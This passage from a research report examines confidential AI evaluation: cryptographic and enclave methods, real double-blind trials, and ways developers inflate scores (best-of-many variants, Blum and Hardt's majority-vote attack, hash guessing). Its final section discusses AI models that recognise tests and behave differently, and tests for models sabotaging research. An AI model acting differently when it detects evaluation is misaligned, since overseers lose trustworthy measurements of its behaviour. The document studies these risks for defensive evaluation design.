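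Zhao and colleagues call the method "contamination-proof". Secret answers can't reach the training data through a web crawl, but a developer could solve the public problems with other software and train on the solutions. The organiser could respond by generating new problems, which is easy for these two types. The method doesn't extend to essays, laboratory plans and most other open-ended tasks, because no short program can check the answers.

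P4Bench is also a poor fit for tests of dangerous abilities. The public could read the questions. A proof can show that a model succeeded but not that it failed, so a developer that wanted its model to look harmless could submit no proofs.

### Hashmarks: publishing hashed answers

Bricman (2023), in *Hashmarks*, proposed a simpler way to publish a test on a sensitive subject, such as biological weapons, without publishing the answers:

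1. Each expert writes questions and hashes the answers, adding the question to the answer before hashing it.
2. An auditor sends the questions to the other experts, who hash their own answers in the same way.
3. The auditor keeps only the questions on which enough experts gave matching hashes.
4. The auditor publishes these questions in plain text with the hashed answers.

The auditor never sees a readable answer. A developer can hash its model's answers and look for matches. Including the question in each hash prevents an attacker from preparing one list of hashed guesses and using it on every question.

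Hashes match only if the wording is identical, so the answers need a standard form, such as the accepted name of a chemical. But an answer that is easy to standardise may also be easy to guess. If the question calls for yes or no, an attacker can hash both and see which matches.

Bricman defends against guessing with a deliberately slow hash function. With his example settings, one processor core can test about one guess a minute. An attacker could try a list of 10,000 chemical names in about a week on one core, or in less than two hours on 100 cores. A language model can shorten the search by ranking the most likely answers. If the correct answer is among its first 100 guesses, one core can find it in under two hours.

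Bricman accepts that slow hashing only increases the computation needed to guess answers. He also argues that a model whose early guesses include the answer already has some of the knowledge. That is a reasonable view of what the test measures, but the attacker still learns which guess is correct, because its hash matches.

The readable questions can also draw attention to a dangerous subject. Bricman suggests adding less sensitive questions as decoys, though this makes the score harder to interpret. If only 10% of the questions matter, a model could score 90% and get every one of those wrong.

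Developers also report their own results, so they can claim a perfect score or hide a high one. Bricman hoped that zero-knowledge proofs would one day solve this problem, and P4Bench partly solves it by making claims of success checkable. *CapBencher* also publishes benchmarks without fully disclosing the correct answers, and aims to detect when a model has overfitted to the test.

### What each method hides

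Only multi-party computation and the combination of encryption and proofs in *pvCNN* hide the questions from the developer.

| Method | Hidden from the developer | Hidden from the evaluator | Trust still needed | Cost | Largest model shown |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Multi-party computation (Rajore and colleagues) | Questions and answers | Weights, but not architecture | Both parties follow the protocol | 12.3 seconds and 39 GB per sample | 7 billion weights |
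| Homomorphic encryption with proofs (*pvCNN*) | Test data | Weights | A service provider that can read intermediate results | Calculation on encrypted data, plus a proof | Image-recognition networks |
| Proof of a score (South and colleagues) | Nothing | Weights, but not the type of architecture | Honest setup of the proof system | 46 minutes per token | 250,000 weights for language; 1.1 million for images |
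| Proof of training and audit (Waiwitlikhit and colleagues) | Nothing | Weights and training data, but not architecture | Honest setup, in one version | $0.42 to $8,456 per audit | Small image and recommender models |
| Proof of a correct answer (Zhao and colleagues) | Reference answers | Weights, architecture and the model's answers | The model itself found the answers | Practical, according to its designers | Leading commercial models, which the proof doesn't cover |
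| Hashed answers (Bricman) | Answers, unless it can guess them | Weights, architecture and the model's answers | Developers report honestly | About one minute on one core per answer | None tested; size makes no difference |

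## Trials between real organisations, 2024 to 2026

Cryptographic protocols are still too slow for long answers from a commercial language model, so the organisations that have tried double-blind evaluation together have used secure enclaves. They held one trial in 2024, using public files instead of secret tests and weights, and two in 2026, using a commercial model and unpublished questions.

### A rehearsal with GPT-2

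OpenMined ran the 2024 trial with staff from Anthropic and the UK's AI Safety Institute (now the AI Security Institute). The trial used public stand-ins for a private Anthropic model and a secret test. Anthropic supplied GPT-2, a small model OpenAI published in 2019, and the institute supplied five rows of CAMEL-bio, a biology dataset. Trask and colleagues believe the trial was the first practical test of H100 enclaves for an AI evaluation across two organisations.

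Each organisation set up a small cluster of servers to hold its file. The enclave ran on a separate machine on Microsoft Azure, with an AMD processor and an NVIDIA H100. The H100's enclave mode was then in public beta. Staff had to change firewall rules before the three systems could connect. Microsoft and NVIDIA, which owned neither the model nor the test, ran the online services that checked the enclave's attestation.

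With everyone on one call, the trial took 28 minutes and 3 seconds. Moving the files into the enclave, running the model and delivering the results took 1 minute and 11 seconds. People spent the other 96% of the time writing the evaluation together and approving it.

That proportion depends heavily on the size of the test. A small model can answer five questions in almost no time, while an agentic test with hundreds of steps per task could run for hours. But the 28 minutes exclude much of the human work, such as setting up the servers and getting permission within each organisation. Trask and colleagues planned to assess the trial partly by how long getting permission took, but they give no figure.

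The outside researcher could see GPT-2's whole architecture. This did no harm because the architecture was already public, but a developer with a secret design would need a way to hide it. OpenMined concedes in its account of the later trials that the 2024 trial did not meet the main goal of protecting two organisations' confidential files.

### Two trials with a commercial model

On 27 August 2026, Isaac and colleagues announced what they called the world's first double-blind evaluation of a proprietary, "frontier class" model. The model was Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, a small, inexpensive model that Google already sold to the public. The AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute (AVERI), a nonprofit, tested it first, and then Singapore's AI Safety Institute tested it.

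The claim to be first applies only to combining a commercial language model with another organisation's closed test. MLCommons had already evaluated encrypted medical-imaging models in Google's Confidential Space, the enclave service that hosted the Gemini trials, as Trask and colleagues mention in their technical report on the trials. Calling Flash-Lite "frontier class" is also generous. A thief would gain much less from it than from Google's most capable model, so the trials are weak evidence that Google would put its best weights through the same procedure.

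AVERI used prompts that no model had processed, taken from the reserve set of AILuminate, the MLCommons safety test. The prompts were designed to elicit help with cyberattacks, violent crime and chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear and explosive weapons, as well as hate speech and encouragement of self-harm. Outside suppliers wrote them under non-disclosure agreements, and MLCommons did not share them widely even within its own working groups. AVERI's representatives had served on the groups that wrote the hazard categories and marking criteria.

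Singapore's institute brought its own private prompts, designed to elicit content that would be harmful in Singapore's context. Much less is public about this trial than about AVERI's, because the experimental part of the technical report covers only the AVERI trial.

AVERI published its own account on the day of the announcement, Carly Tryens's *AVERI Pilot Report: The World's First Double-Blind Evaluation of a Proprietary Language Model*. MINT Research's *Frontier AI Oversight and Governance* (2026) summarises that report. MLCommons also posted an account, according to OpenMined.

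The enclave for AVERI's trial ran on one Google Cloud machine with an Intel TDX processor and a single H100 with 80 gigabytes of memory. Publishing these details reveals information about the model's size. If all of Flash-Lite's weights were in the GPU's memory, the model has fewer than 40 billion weights at two bytes each, or fewer than 80 billion at one byte each. A developer that wants to hide its model's size would have to use a larger machine than it needs.

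### The seven steps

Trask and colleagues describe a general procedure in seven steps. With the known details of AVERI's trial filled in, it went as follows:

1. Google prepared the weights and inference code. AVERI prepared the reserve prompts and its evaluation code.
2. One party started the enclave on Google Cloud and loaded PySyft. Under the procedure, that party pays for the machine.
3. Google and AVERI each asked the enclave for a signed hash of its software.
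4. If they needed to, they could exchange mock files or agree on a standard interface.
5. Both sides uploaded their code and encrypted files. Google sent the weights uncompressed.
6. Each side reviewed the other's code and approved it, although AVERI couldn't inspect all of Google's.
7. The enclave ran the model on the prompts and released encrypted answers. AVERI decrypted them, and its staff marked them.

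Steps 5 and 6 may have happened in a safer order in practice. According to MINT Research, the parties approved the code before the encrypted prompts and weights entered the enclave, as in 2024.

### Where the trial departed from the design

Trask and colleagues are open about several weaknesses in the set-up. The table compares their design with what happened in AVERI's trial.

| Design | AVERI's trial | What AVERI had to trust |
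|---|---|---|
| Hidden code uses only open-source operations on an allow-list | Google's code included proprietary methods, so AVERI couldn't inspect or allow-list all of it | The unread code didn't record the prompts or send them out |
| Anyone can rebuild all the software above the firmware and compare hashes | Each build of the enclave's operating system needs private signing keys, so outsiders can't reproduce it | Google's build process |
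| Each party checks the attestation for itself, with no central service | Google's services signed and verified the attestation report | Google reported the measurements honestly |
| Only aggregate results leave the enclave | AVERI received the individual answers and marked them | Nobody else could decrypt the answers, which might repeat parts of the prompts |

The most serious of these gaps is that the code went unread. To fix this, Google would have had to rewrite the software that runs Gemini so that it used only layers from open-source libraries, and the project's engineers judged this too much work for a pilot. AVERI knew about the problem and accepted it.

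The set-up reduced the risk by having Google's model server exchange data through Unix domain sockets, which connect programs on the same machine and so couldn't carry the prompts to another computer. But Trask and colleagues don't describe what would have stopped the server from also opening a network connection.

The operating system is less worrying. Its source code is open, Google publishes the expected measurements, and an outside party has validated the build process. To substitute a harmful version, Google would probably have to publish a measurement for it, which other customers could see. But those customers couldn't rebuild the system to find out what code the measurement represented.

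Google's part in the attestation matters more because Google also owned the model and ran the cloud. Trask and colleagues argue that Google would have to collude with the chip manufacturer to break the enclave. Their argument assumes that the evaluator can check the chip's report without relying on the cloud company, which AVERI could not fully do. But the software also included NVIDIA's attestation tools, so the evidence about the GPU may not have come from Google alone.

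AVERI was still better protected than it would have been by a no-logging promise, and Google would have risked a great deal by cheating in a trial that four other organisations had publicly joined. But Trask and colleagues' claim of "cryptographic guarantees" that the developer doesn't receive the prompts is too strong, because the developer supplies code that nobody else has read and also vouches for the machine.

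In the 2024 trial, both sides could read all the code, which exposed the architecture. In the 2026 trial, Google kept part of its code secret, which prevented a full review. Neither trial hid a model's architecture while letting the evaluator confirm that the hidden code was safe. Trask and colleagues listed architecture-masking software as future work in 2024 and still do.

AVERI could have refused these terms, but it would probably have lost the chance to run the trial. NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026) describes a "lopsided power dynamic" between outside evaluators and AI companies, with no uniform rules to support the evaluators. A government institute with a legal right to test the model could insist on better terms.

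### Scores and timings that nobody published

Isaac and colleagues refer readers to the technical report for their findings, but the report gives no scores. Neither document reveals how many prompts AVERI used, how many of Gemini's answers were unsafe, how long the test took or what it cost. The same information is missing for Singapore's trial.

The method requires the prompts to stay secret, but the score could have been published, because a single score on 1,000 prompts would reveal almost nothing about them. Publishing it alongside Flash-Lite's score on older AILuminate prompts would also have shown whether the model did worse on questions it couldn't have been trained on, which is the main reason to use this method.

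The trials also did not measure how the enclave affects speed. Trask and colleagues claim an overhead below 5%, but that figure comes from NVIDIA, and the 2024 report also cites an outside source for its similar figure. Neither report gives the time for the same test with the enclave switched off, which would have been easy to measure on the same machine. Pour Demain's trial with GLM-5.1 did make that comparison, and the slowdown was larger.

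Nearly all the published detail comes from the participants. Of the technical report's 30 authors, 15 list Google as an affiliation. The first author, Andrew Trask, lists both Google and OpenMined, whose PySyft software was used in the trials. OpenMined names Google among PySyft's early funders. Outside specialists don't seem to have published a critical review of the trials, so the best criticism available is the limitations that Trask and colleagues, to their credit, disclose.

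An outsider also can't check whether the prompts stayed secret. AVERI could later look for signs of a leak by comparing a future Gemini model's scores on the same prompts with its scores on new ones of equal difficulty, though similar scores wouldn't rule out a leak.

### Why approval takes longer than computing

Trask and colleagues conclude in both reports that the main obstacle is getting people to agree. After the 2024 trial, they called for research into shortening the approval process, and in 2026 they named legal agreements and code review as the bottleneck.

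The explanation is plausible. A developer's lawyers have to decide who is liable for a leak, its security staff have to approve new software that handles the weights, and its engineers have to make the model run in an unfamiliar environment. The evaluator needs people who can judge whether the other side's code is safe. More GPUs can speed up the test, but not the legal and code reviews. If an engineer fixes a bug, the program's hash changes, and both sides have to approve the new version.

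The evidence is weaker than the agreement between the reports suggests. The 2026 report cites the 2024 trial for this conclusion and gives no timings of its own, so the only published measurement comes from a test with five questions. The two Gemini trials could have provided a better measurement. Singapore's institute tested the same model after AVERI had finished, and if its review went much faster, most of the effort may be needed only once. Neither Google nor OpenMined has published a comparison of the two review times.

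Participants in 2024 complained that the process showed them too much technical detail. They wanted something like the lock icon in a web browser, which shows that a connection is secure without making the user read certificates. Two years later, Trask and colleagues still describe such an icon as the long-term goal. The interviews for *Designing for Secure Enclave Collaboration* had revealed the same problem before the first trial.

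A browser can show that a connection is secure with a simple lock icon because other organisations have already done the checking. Certificate authorities confirm who controls a website, and browser makers decide which authorities to trust. For enclaves, a trusted reviewer could approve a standard operating system and a standard version of PySyft once, and later evaluators could rely on that approval. They would have less to review each time, but the approval wouldn't cover inference code that changes with every model. The lock icon is similarly limited, since it shows that the connection is encrypted but not that the website is honest.

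Larger models could also make computing the bottleneck again. A model with a trillion weights, at two bytes per weight, takes up 2 terabytes, which would fill the memory of at least 25 H100s. The test would need several servers with encrypted connections between them. Pour Demain has run a model across eight GPUs, but Trask and colleagues warn that in larger clusters the timing of messages between GPUs could leak information about the model. The parties would also have to agree on who pays for the machines.

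### The US government's agreement with OpenMined

OpenMined made an agreement with the US government before the Gemini trials. In March 2026, NIST's *CAISI signs CRADA with OpenMined to Enable Secure AI Evaluations* (2026) announced that NIST's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) would work with OpenMined on evaluations in which the data, the model or the benchmark has to stay confidential. A CRADA is a research agreement between a federal laboratory and an outside partner. CAISI has since become the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI).

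The two organisations plan to run evaluations with PySyft and use what they learn to inform voluntary standards. NIST also wants evaluators to have access to real-world data that owners can't share freely, so that they can measure things other than safety, such as AI's effect on workers' productivity. The announcement doesn't name a developer that has agreed to take part or set a date for a trial.

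CAISI already works on tests that would suit the method. It helped Scale AI develop the DualChem chemistry test, and a Scale executive told FedScoop that withholding the data was key to trusting the results. Scale has tested roughly 30 leading models with it. If Scale used the developers' ordinary APIs, the questions passed through the developers' servers in readable form.

NIST's sequestered testing programme keeps only the test secret. According to NIST's *AITE*, it began in July 2026 and relies on developers to volunteer their models. The first tasks involve image analysis for quantum science, genomics and public safety. The programme avoids most of the negotiation that a double-blind trial requires, but developers have to trust NIST with their models, which a company with valuable secret weights may be unwilling to do.

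### Uptake since August 2026

No other developer of leading models seems to have announced a double-blind evaluation since Google did, though outside testing in general is growing. In September 2026, six companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, signed a voluntary document at the White House promising to work with "an independent external auditor or evaluator", according to NPR. A company can keep that promise and still require the evaluator to send its questions in readable form.

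Developers have been quicker to adopt enclaves to protect their customers' data. Kerner (2026), in *Cohere's Model Vault now encrypts AI inference*, reports that the Canadian company Cohere has added enclave protection to a service for business customers, so that neither Cohere nor the cloud company can read the customers' prompts. Cohere also plans to publish all the software that serves the model, so independent auditors can check that it doesn't log or leak data. If Cohere does publish it, an evaluator could read the kind of code that Google kept closed in AVERI's trial.

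OpenAI is testing a similar service, Private Inference, with a small group of companies. *OpenAI тестирует ИИ с защитой корпоративных запросов прямо во время обработки* (2026), an article on the Russian technology site iXBT, reports that OpenAI announced this on 25 November and hasn't set a date for a wider release. It also reports that Anthropic has given business customers access to a test version of its Enterprise Frontier Safeguards, the system that lets companies keep their own logs.

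These services could make double-blind evaluation much simpler, because the parties wouldn't need to negotiate a separate trial for each test. An evaluator could sign up as an ordinary customer, check the attestation and send its secret questions to an enclave where the developer can't read them. The weights would stay in the developer's enclave, and the evaluator would be testing the model that customers use.

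An evaluator would still need OpenAI to give it access to the service, and enough information about the software to be confident that the questions stayed inside. OpenAI's companion system, Private Safety Processing, checks requests for signs of misuse without storing customers' data. If it also covered an evaluator's requests, questions about weapons or hacking might trigger it, and the evaluator would need to know what information OpenAI received as a result.

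Recent trouble at smaller companies is a reason for caution. *How to hunt for Backdoors in Private Inference* (Miller, 2026) describes an experiment in which the security researcher HD Moore put fake secrets into prompts, sent them to AI providers and watched for anyone who tried to use them. OpenRouter, which passes customers' requests to many AI providers, then disconnected three of them. One was apparently Phala, which runs models only in enclaves. This is striking because enclave-based providers handle no more than 0.5% of OpenRouter's traffic, but three cases are too few to show that enclaves make leaks more likely. The disconnection also isn't evidence that anyone broke Phala's enclave.

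Evaluators could borrow Moore's method. A test of hacking abilities might include a password for a decoy account that exists only in that test. If someone tried to log in with it, the evaluator would know that the prompt had leaked. This would not detect a developer who trained on the questions but never used the password.

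## Gaming that needs no sight of the test

Even if the enclave works perfectly and nobody at the developer sees any of the evaluator's 1,000 questions, the developer still chooses which model to submit, learns its score and usually knows the subject of the test. It can use all of this to raise the score without improving the ability the evaluator wants to measure. The model may also behave differently if it detects that it is being tested.

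### Publishing the best of many attempts

Every score depends partly on luck, so a developer that submits several equally good variants of a model and publishes only the highest score is publishing the luckiest one. The table shows how far that score should exceed the true accuracy of 60% on average, if each variant's luck is independent of the others'.

| Variants tested | Excess in standard errors | Excess on 1,000 questions | Excess on 120 questions |
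|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.56 | 0.9 points | 2.5 points |
| 10 | 1.54 | 2.4 points | 6.9 points |
| 27 | 2.00 | 3.1 points | 8.9 points |
| 100 | 2.51 | 3.9 points | 11.2 points |

Variants of one model tend to get the same questions right, which reduces the excess. A correlation of 0.75 between their scores halves it. If the variants also differ in quality, the developer may have found a better model, but its published score will still tend to be too high.

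The 27 in the table is the number of private variants that Meta tested on the voting site LMArena before it released Llama 4. Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025) counted them in *The Leaderboard Illusion*, which examined two million comparisons from the site. Google had 10. Including the site's separate leaderboard for vision, Meta had 43. Developers could withdraw a variant without publishing its score. Nobody could have memorised the test, because visitors wrote the questions while using the site.

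Singh and colleagues couldn't see the private variants' scores, so they ran their own experiment. They submitted two identical copies of Aya-Vision-8B, which scored 1052 and 1069, with four other models ranked between them. Two different versions of a larger model scored 1059 and 1097, with nine models in between.

The site's operators disputed much of this. LMArena's *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup* points out that the margins of error for the identical copies overlap, so the gap is statistical noise. That is true, but a developer can exploit this noise by keeping the best of many scores. LMArena also denies favouring large companies, and says any developer could test as many variants as the site had room for.

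The two sides disagree most about the size of the effect. Singh and colleagues simulated it and reported a gain of about 100 points from 10 variants in one place and about 50 points from 20 variants in another. LMArena objects that the result depends on how much the simulated variants differ, which the researchers chose. It estimates a gain of about 11 points after 50 tests with 3,000 votes, shrinking towards zero as new votes arrive.

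The Aya experiment suggests a figure in between. Each score had a margin of error of about 21 points. If that is the usual 95% interval, the standard error is about 11 points, and the best of 27 equally good models would score about 21 points too high. More votes would reduce this inflation. Both sides also have a stake in the answer. Several of the researchers work for Cohere, which enters its own models on the leaderboard.

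Luck affects scores more on small tests. *The ARC of Progress towards AGI* (2026), a survey of work on the ARC-AGI puzzles, found that systems tested on fewer than 100 tasks reported an average score of 65.6%, compared with 38.8% for those tested on at least 100. Selective reporting could explain part of that gap, but the smaller sets may also have contained easier tasks.

Singh and colleagues recommend publishing every score, with no withdrawals, and limiting each developer to perhaps three private variants at a time. LMArena's September 2025 policy still allowed several variants but kept the score preliminary until new votes came in. New votes remove the bias because the luck that helped a variant win doesn't carry over to them.

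An evaluator with a secret test can do the same by letting the developer choose its variant on one set of questions and publishing the score from another. Splitting 1,000 questions in half raises the typical error of each score from 1.5 to 2.2 points. The evaluator could instead publish how many variants the developer submitted, which requires no split and lets readers discount the result.

### Learning the answers from the scores

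A developer that gets a score after each attempt can also use that score to improve its next attempt. It might try 30 training settings and keep the changes that raised the score. Some of those changes make the model better in general, while others happen to help only on the test's questions.

Blum and Hardt (2015), in *The Ladder*, show how far this can go with an attack that requires no knowledge of the subject. Suppose the test has 1,000 yes-or-no questions:

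1. The attacker submits 100 sets of random answers and receives 100 scores, all close to 50%.
2. It keeps the sets that scored at least 50%. Each agrees with the hidden answers slightly more often than chance.
3. For each question, it takes the majority answer among the sets it kept.

The majority answers would score about 57%, or about 71% after 1,000 random sets. They would still score 50% on new questions.

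Blum and Hardt had in mind contests on sites such as Kaggle, where entrants can see the questions but not the answers. The attack would also work in a double-blind evaluation. The developer could build each variant to choose yes or no from a hash of the question combined with a number unique to that variant. The final model could then recompute all the earlier variants' answers inside the enclave and take the majority, without the developer ever seeing a question. An evaluator who read the answers would notice that dozens of models were guessing at random, but one who received only total scores might not.

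Rounding the scores does not necessarily stop the attack. Blum and Hardt prove that it still works if each score is wrong by up to 1/√n, where n is the number of questions, which is about three percentage points for 1,000 questions.

Their solution, called the Ladder, limits how often the developer learns anything new. The evaluator releases a new score only if it beats the developer's previous best by a set margin, and otherwise repeats the previous best. Random variations then mostly produce no feedback. The bounds show how the error in the best published score depends on the number of runs, k:

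- With exact scores, the attack can produce an error that grows in proportion to √(k/n).
- With the Ladder, the error is at most on the order of (log(kn)/n)^(1/3), whatever the developer does.
- No method can guarantee an error below the order of √(log k/n).

Raising the number of runs from 100 to 10,000 on a 1,000-question test increases the first expression tenfold but the second by only about 12%. The Ladder works because scores can't rise above 100%, so a developer can beat its previous best score by a fixed margin only a limited number of times.

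These bounds describe how the error grows, but the guarantees are weak for small tests. With 100 runs on 1,000 questions, Blum and Hardt's theorem guarantees only that the error stays below about 33 points, with 95% confidence. Lowering that limit to three points would take about a million questions. In their simulated attack on 4,000 hidden labels, the Ladder did much better than its guarantee, allowing only a small bias.

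The Ladder also depends on the evaluator knowing who is submitting. *Toward a Better Understanding of Leaderboard* (2015) finds that the number of questions needed for a given accuracy grows in proportion to the number of accounts one participant holds. An evaluator should therefore count a company's subsidiaries and product teams as one developer.

### A test set that can be used again

*Generalization in Adaptive Data Analysis and Holdout Reuse* (Dwork, Feldman and colleagues, 2015) introduces another method, Thresholdout, which uses a practice set alongside the secret one. The developer can use the practice set freely. When it wants to check a result, the evaluator compares the model's scores on the two sets. If they are within a threshold of each other, such as four points, the evaluator returns the practice score, so the developer learns only that the secret score is close. If they differ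 by more, the evaluator returns the secret score with random noise added.

Each large difference uses up part of a fixed budget, and the evaluator stops answering when the budget runs out. The evaluator also adds noise to the threshold, so the developer can't work out the secret score by finding exactly where the answer changes.

Let m be the number of checks, B the budget, τ the largest acceptable error and β the acceptable chance of exceeding it. Dwork and colleagues prove that the number of secret questions needed is on the order of

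(ln(m/β)/τ²) · min{B, √(B ln(ln(m/β)/τ))}.

The number of checks appears only inside logarithms, so honest checks have very little effect on the limit. The budget matters much more, because the developer learns most about the secret set when the two scores differ. *The reusable holdout* (Hardt, 2015) summarises the limit as a permitted number of uses that grows roughly as the square of the set's size.

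Dwork and colleagues demonstrated the problem with data that contained nothing to learn. They generated 10,000 practice examples and 10,000 secret ones, each with 10,000 random attributes and a random label, so no method could truly predict the labels more than half the time. But when they used the secret set to help choose 500 attributes and then tested the resulting classifier on the same set, its measured accuracy was above 63%. This false gain disappeared when they used Thresholdout.

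That experiment used looser settings than the proof requires. With the proof's constants, an evaluator would need about 1.4 million secret questions to allow 100 checks and keep the error below ten points, even with a budget of one. The method is therefore useful as a design for a small test, but the proof doesn't guarantee that it works at that size.

### Whether developers overfit in practice

The evidence from real contests is more reassuring than the theory. *Preserving Statistical Validity in Adaptive Data Analysis* (2014) said that Kaggle contests frequently showed significant overfitting to reused test sets. Blum and Hardt then found little overfitting in a Kaggle contest on photo quality with 200 teams and 1,785 usable submissions. *Rip van Winkle's Razor* (2021) reports that a later study, which compared results on reused and new test sets in about a hundred Kaggle contests, also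 found little evidence of substantial overfitting.

Researchers have reused the image-recognition benchmarks CIFAR-10 and ImageNet for years. When others built new test sets by the same procedures, accuracy fell by 3–15% on CIFAR-10 and 11–14% on ImageNet. *On Hyperparameter Tuning on the Test Set* (2026) attributes most of the drop to slight differences between the old and new images rather than to overfitting. ImageNet also has many possible labels for each image, and *The advantages of multiple classes for reducing overfitting from test set reuse* (2019) argues that this makes a test harder to overfit. A secret test of yes-or-no questions would have less of this protection.

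Blum and Hardt suggest another reason. If people use a test only to check whether their latest version clearly beats the previous one, they are in effect following the Ladder voluntarily. Results for smaller-scale tuning are similar. *Overtuning in Hyperparameter Optimization* (2025) found no harm from tuning too closely to the validation data in about 60% of the searches it analysed, and some harm in the rest.

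These results may not apply to a secret test of a commercial model. Kaggle's photo contest used 3,600 examples for its public scores, and ImageNet's test set has 50,000, whereas an evaluator might have a few hundred questions that took specialists months to write. Most contestants also weren't trying to attack the test. A company with a large product launch at stake has more reason to try, and it can automate its attempts.

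Four competitions between 2020 and 2024 used the same 100 private tasks from ARC Prize's first benchmark and gave entrants an estimated 10,000 scores, according to *ARC-AGI-2* (2025). The paper warns that entrants could work out characteristics of the hidden tasks by watching how changes to their programs affected the scores, but it doesn't measure how much anyone gained.

### How often to run a test, and when to retire it

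An evaluator can estimate the worst case from the amount of feedback the developer has received. Dwork and colleagues point out that b bits of feedback allow at most 2^b different histories, and so at most 2^b different final models. If n questions are a random sample from a larger pool, the final score will be within

√((b ln 2 + ln(2/δ))/(2n))

of the true accuracy, except with probability δ. The table applies this to 1,000 questions with δ at 5%, counting an exact score as 10 bits.

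| Feedback before the final run | Bits | Largest error |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 4.3 points |
| One pass or fail | 1 | 4.7 points |
| One exact score, or ten passes or fails | 10 | 7.3 points |
| Up to 100 passes or fails, stopping at the third pass | 17 | 8.9 points |
| Ten exact scores | 100 | 19 points |
| 100 exact scores | 1,000 | 59 points, which is no useful guarantee |

The errors in the table are upper limits that hold even if the developer tries to cheat, so honest use would normally produce much smaller errors. As the fourth row shows, a rare "pass" is useful because the developer learns less from a hundred results that are nearly all "fail" than from two exact scores.

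For a high-stakes test of this size, the evaluator should therefore allow at most one exact score before the final run. The parties should agree on the limit before the first run and count every variant against it. If the developer needs more frequent progress reports, the evaluator can give a pass or fail against a fixed threshold.

The evaluator can also use the version of the Ladder that calculates the margin from the models' results. It requires an improvement larger than s/√n, where n is the number of questions and s is the standard deviation of the question-by-question difference between the new model and the previous best. On a test of 1,000 questions, the margin is about one percentage point if the two models get different results on 10% of the questions, and about 1.7 points if they differ on 30%. Blum and Hardt describe this version as a practical rule, since their proof covers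 only the fixed margin.

A published score counts as feedback even if the evaluator never sends it to the developer, who can still read it. The evaluator should retire a test set once the developer has received the agreed amount of feedback from it. Waiting for suspicious results is unreliable because overfitting looks much like progress and may not raise suspicion.

Developers can still use retired test questions to tune their models. The textbook *Dive into Deep Learning* (2021) recommends keeping several test sets and turning the old one into a validation set after each round. If the old questions are dangerous, the evaluator can keep them secret and give developers only their models' scores on them.

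*ARC Prize 2024* (2024) proposed separate semi-private and private sets for ARC-AGI-2 and claims that this eliminates the risk of overfitting to the private set. That is true for the first competition, but once the organisers publish final scores, entrants can learn from them before the next one. The risk is then much smaller than with thousands of scores, but not zero.

### Training on look-alike questions

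Limiting feedback does not stop a developer that knows what kind of test to expect from preparing its model for it. If the evaluator announces 1,000 multiple-choice questions on laboratory chemistry, the developer can commission 20,000 similar ones and train the model on them.

Singh and colleagues trained versions of a model on the same total amount of data but varied the share that came from LMArena. As that share rose from zero to 70%, the model's win rate on ArenaHard, a fixed set of 500 questions similar to LMArena's, rose from 23.5% to 49.9%. Results on other tasks improved little. LMArena replies that a language model judges ArenaHard, so the experiment doesn't show how human voters would have responded. This is a fair objection to the claim about LMArena's own rankings, but the experiment still shows that training on similar material can greatly improve one kind of score.

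LMArena sent developers real questions whenever visitors used their models, so developers didn't need to write look-alikes. Singh and colleagues estimate that Google and OpenAI each received about a fifth of the site's data. Testing more variants gave developers more data and more chances at a lucky score. Singh and colleagues' own share of the prompts rose from 5.9% with one variant to 19.4% with three.

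Training a model for a test isn't necessarily cheating. A model trained on 20,000 chemistry questions may learn chemistry, in which case its higher score is accurate. The score misleads only if the improvement is limited to questions in that style. Safety tests are especially vulnerable to this problem. A developer could train its model to refuse blunt requests for help with a weapon, but the model might still help someone who spreads the same request over ten innocent-looking messages.

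Evaluators can check for this by writing some questions in a format they have never announced. If a model scores 85% on multiple choice but only 60% when it has to write out answers to equally hard questions, its training may have been too narrow. Evaluators should also run older models on both formats, since the written format may be harder for every model.

Evaluators can also keep the weighting of different topics secret. In *Public AI Benchmarks Are Broken, But Are Private Benchmarks the Answer?*, Truong, Wang and colleagues discuss an economic model in which the examiner announces two possible sets of weights and chooses between them at random. A test-taker who dislikes risk then has to prepare for both. An evaluator could randomize the weights of five areas of chemistry in the same way, which would make it risky to train a model for only one.

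Truong and colleagues recommend that evaluators keep a test's questions and marking thresholds private but publish what the test measures and the evidence that it does so. Their example is the SAT, the American college admissions exam, whose organisers keep current questions confidential but publish detailed specifications. This approach still allows some training on similar questions, because developers can use any useful description of a test to work out what to practise.

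### When a model recognises a test

Volkswagen's cars used software to recognise an official emissions test. According to the US regulator's notice, which Bucknall and colleagues quote, the software relied on inputs that precisely matched the published procedure.

A secret procedure would have made that software harder to write, because Volkswagen's engineers couldn't have matched a sequence of speeds they had never seen. But the software could still have checked for signs common to most laboratory tests, such as wheels that turn for twenty minutes while the steering wheel stays still. To prevent that, the regulator would have had to make the car's sensor readings during the test resemble those from ordinary driving, or measure emissions on the road.

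The same limits apply to a double-blind evaluation. Secret questions stop a developer from giving its model a list of test items to watch for, but the model can still notice that it is getting a long series of unrelated questions, each with four options and no conversation around them. The developer can also submit a more cautious model, which doesn't need to detect the test.

*Defeat Devices in AI Systems* (2026) applies "defeat device", the legal term for Volkswagen's software, to AI models. It argues that training alone can produce a model that detects tests and changes its behaviour, even if nobody deliberately writes a detector. If developers reward good behaviour mainly in situations that look like tests, a model that behaves well only in those situations can earn as much reward as one that always behaves well. The paper cites several studies from 2024 and 2025 that cast doubt on the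 assumption that models behave the same way in tests and in use. It also calls for controlled training experiments to find out where the behaviour comes from, so its claim about the cause is less certain than the evidence that behaviour can differ.

Researchers are trying to distinguish harmless recognition of a test from recognition that invalidates it. In *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* (2026), the UK's AI Security Institute tests whether models would sabotage research, and compares records of a model's work in real use with its work on test scenarios. If a model suspects a test because the task itself is unusual, and the same task would make it equally suspicious in real use, the test still predicts its behaviour. Suspicion caused by the surroundings, such as a folder of files with obviously invented names, is more damaging because those cues are missing in real use.

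Keeping both the tests and the weights secret can make the test environment less realistic. An enclave without internet access has to use saved web pages and simulated services, which a capable model may detect. The evaluator also has to build the environment with a mock model, so it can't learn in advance which details the real model would recognize as signs of a test. And if only a total score leaves the enclave, nobody can check the model's reasoning for evidence that it detected the test.

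The evaluator can fix part of this with the kind of classifier described earlier, which reads the model's activations inside the enclave. For comparison, the evaluator can also run it on records of ordinary use, if the developer has users' permission to supply them. A low reading is weak evidence that the model didn't recognize the test, since the classifier may miss forms of recognition that its training examples didn't include.

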